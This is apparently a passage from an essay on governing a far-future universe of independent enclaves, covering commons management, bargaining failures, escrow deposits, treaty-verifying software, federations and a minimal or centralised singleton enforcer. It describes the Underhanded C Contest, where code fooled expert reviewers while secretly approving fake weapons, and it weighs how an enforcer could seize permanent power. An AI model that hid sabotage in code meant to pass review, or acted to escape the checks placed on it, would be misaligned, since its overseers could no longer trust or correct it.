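Independent powers can sometimes keep common rules without a higher authority. Assadi cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom's account of Alanya, a fishing community in Turkey. In the 1970s, too many boats threatened the catch, so the fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats didn't interfere with each other. Each licensed fisher drew a spot by lot and moved one place along every day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots over the year. The fishers watched for cheats and enforced the rules themselves.

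Alanya is one of several places where people have managed a shared resource themselves. Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have protected common land for centuries without relying on the state, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines have shared scarce water in the same way. States have also protected a shared resource by agreeing to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

These cases disprove the claim that only a ruler can protect a shared resource, but they are weaker evidence about stars. A fisher who finds someone else in the best spot can complain immediately, and the two will meet again at the harbour the next morning, but an enclave might not learn of a violation for decades. Overfishing is also easier to reverse than the seizure of an empty star, since a thief who has spent a thousand years fortifying the star can refuse to give it back. Alanya's approach would work best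 for rules that neighbours can check from a distance, such as a ban on collecting all the light of an unowned star, because a violation would visibly dim the star.

Assadi describes two obstacles that could stop even rational enclaves from reaching an agreement. One is that they may not know the same things. Suppose two enclaves dispute 100 stars, and a war would destroy the value of 20. If both agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 48 stars' worth from fighting and the second can expect 32. Any split that gives the first between 48 and 68 stars is better for both than war. But if the first secretly thinks its chance is 75 per cent, and the second thinks its own is 60 per cent, they will demand at least 60 and 48 stars, which add up to 108, so no split can satisfy both.

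Sharing their military secrets might correct these beliefs, but it could also show each side how to defeat the other. A zero-knowledge proof might solve this problem, because it is a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. An enclave might prove that it could retaliate after an attack without revealing where its weapons were. Reliable lie detection could help leaders show that they were determined to fight. But technology may improve deception just as much, and Assadi thinks it is far too early to be confident whether detection or deception will be more effective.

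The other obstacle is that enclaves may not be able to commit themselves to keeping an agreement. Suppose the two enclaves agree to a 60–40 split, and the extra territory raises the first enclave's chance of winning a later war to 80 per cent. It could then expect to get the equivalent of 64 stars by fighting, so it would have a reason to demand more. The second enclave can foresee this and may prefer to fight before it hands anything over.

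Each side could put titles to stars in escrow, as in a moral trade. This deters cheating if

deposit × chance of detection > gain from cheating.

An enclave that could gain ten stars by cheating, with an even chance of getting caught, would need to deposit more than twenty. Deposits could work well for small disputes, but an enclave that could gain control of a thousand systems by cheating might not own enough to cover the deposit.

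Treaty bots could also enforce the agreement, but one of the rivals building them might sabotage the design. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write software that would check, under a fictional disarmament treaty, whether an object was a nuclear weapon. The code had to look honest to expert reviewers while secretly approving fakes. The winning program accepted objects that contained very little nuclear material, so a country could have received credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. A programming language that allowed mathematical proofs of what the software did might have prevented that trick, but the parties could still have misunderstood what they had proved.

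Some people expect advanced AIs to avoid these problems by showing each other their code and modifying themselves so that they can't break a promise. Assadi doubts that this will be easy. If such AIs resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about each other's motives from code than we learn about a person's motives from a brain scan.

A federation could combine these tools. Its members might jointly own inspectors, keep deposits in many places and vote on new rules, so that one enclave couldn't block every decision. But it would still depend on its members' willingness to act against a powerful one. If one member grew much faster than the rest, the federation could turn into an empire or break up.

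### What would keep an enforcer minimal

Nearly all the enclaves might agree to an enforcer that guaranteed security and did little else. It would be a singleton if they could never remove it. Suppose a thousand equal enclaves create an enforcer as strong as 100 of them. It could defeat any 99 rebel enclaves, but if it became a tyrant, all the enclaves together could defeat it. It would be a federation's army rather than a singleton, because it couldn't prevent every threat to its own supremacy. An enforcer as strong as 2,000 enclaves would be a singleton, and only its own design would keep it from ruling them.

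The weaker enforcer may be less safe than it looks, because the enclaves might not manage to act together against it. At least 101 of them would have to learn what had happened, agree on a plan and attack, even though their messages would take years to arrive. The enforcer could defeat them one system at a time before the rest heard about it. They would have a better chance if each already had permission to resist without a vote.

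The enforcer's duties would also tend to grow. If it only stopped attacks, the festival enclave would keep its star but might still lose every unclaimed star to its faster neighbours. The enclaves might therefore ask the enforcer to divide territory, then to prohibit threats, prevent universe-wide disasters and, like UniGov, protect people who want to leave. Each request is reasonable, but to do all of this the enforcer would need inspectors in every laboratory and access to every computer that ran a mind, which would let it find out almost everything about everyone.

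Founders could try to make the singleton's duties permanent, but that would make their mistakes permanent too. If they allowed amendments, anyone who controlled enough votes could turn it into something else. As a compromise, they could let a majority of enclaves remove powers but require nearly all of them to add one. The founders could also separate the inspectors from the weapons, and make each weapon unusable unless several neighbouring enclaves approved. That would make a takeover harder, but it would also slow the response to a real attack.

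Hanson asks whether a simple, modular design would be enough to stop a world government from decaying. An enforcer with few duties would have fewer parts to become entangled. *A Brief Chat on World Government* is a forum dialogue about organisations that face no rivals. One speaker expects such organisations to decay until two simultaneous crises destroy them, and would prefer a coordinating body above many smaller units. Those units could fail one at a time, and their neighbours could take over their work.

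If defence turned out to be much easier than attack, the enforcer might only need to be temporary. It could divide the stars, protect young settlements until they had built their own defences, and then disappear. The founders could make this more likely by giving it a stock of fuel and weapons that it couldn't replace. It would then become weaker relative to the enclaves as they grew, even if it wanted to keep its power. But once it was gone, the enclaves would have no enforcer to protect them if a breakthrough made attack easy again.

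### Four arrangements side by side

Except in the last column, the table compares these arrangements on the assumption that each works roughly as its founders intended. The "centralised singleton" directs most activity itself instead of leaving it to enclaves.

| Arrangement | Survival | Share | Fidelity | Diversity | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated enclave universe | Good if defence is dominant, poor for weak enclaves otherwise | Falls for slow growers until every star has an owner | At risk from fear of rivals as well as internal drift | High at first, but competition may reduce it | Powers that want only growth take nearly everything, or blackmailers cause vast suffering |
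| Federation | Good while members will defend one another | Stable if members agree on a division and keep to it | Less pressure from rivals, but no protection from internal drift | High | A member outgrows the rest and conquers them, or the federation collapses into war |
| Minimal singleton | Very good while it keeps to its duties | Secure if it divides territory or limits growth | Little pressure from rivals, but internal drift continues | High, within a few common rules | It expands its duties and becomes a permanent tyranny |
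| Centralised singleton | Depends on what it values | Whatever it allows | Potentially very high for its own values, uncertain for everyone else's | As much as it wants | A permanent tyranny from the start, with nowhere to escape to |
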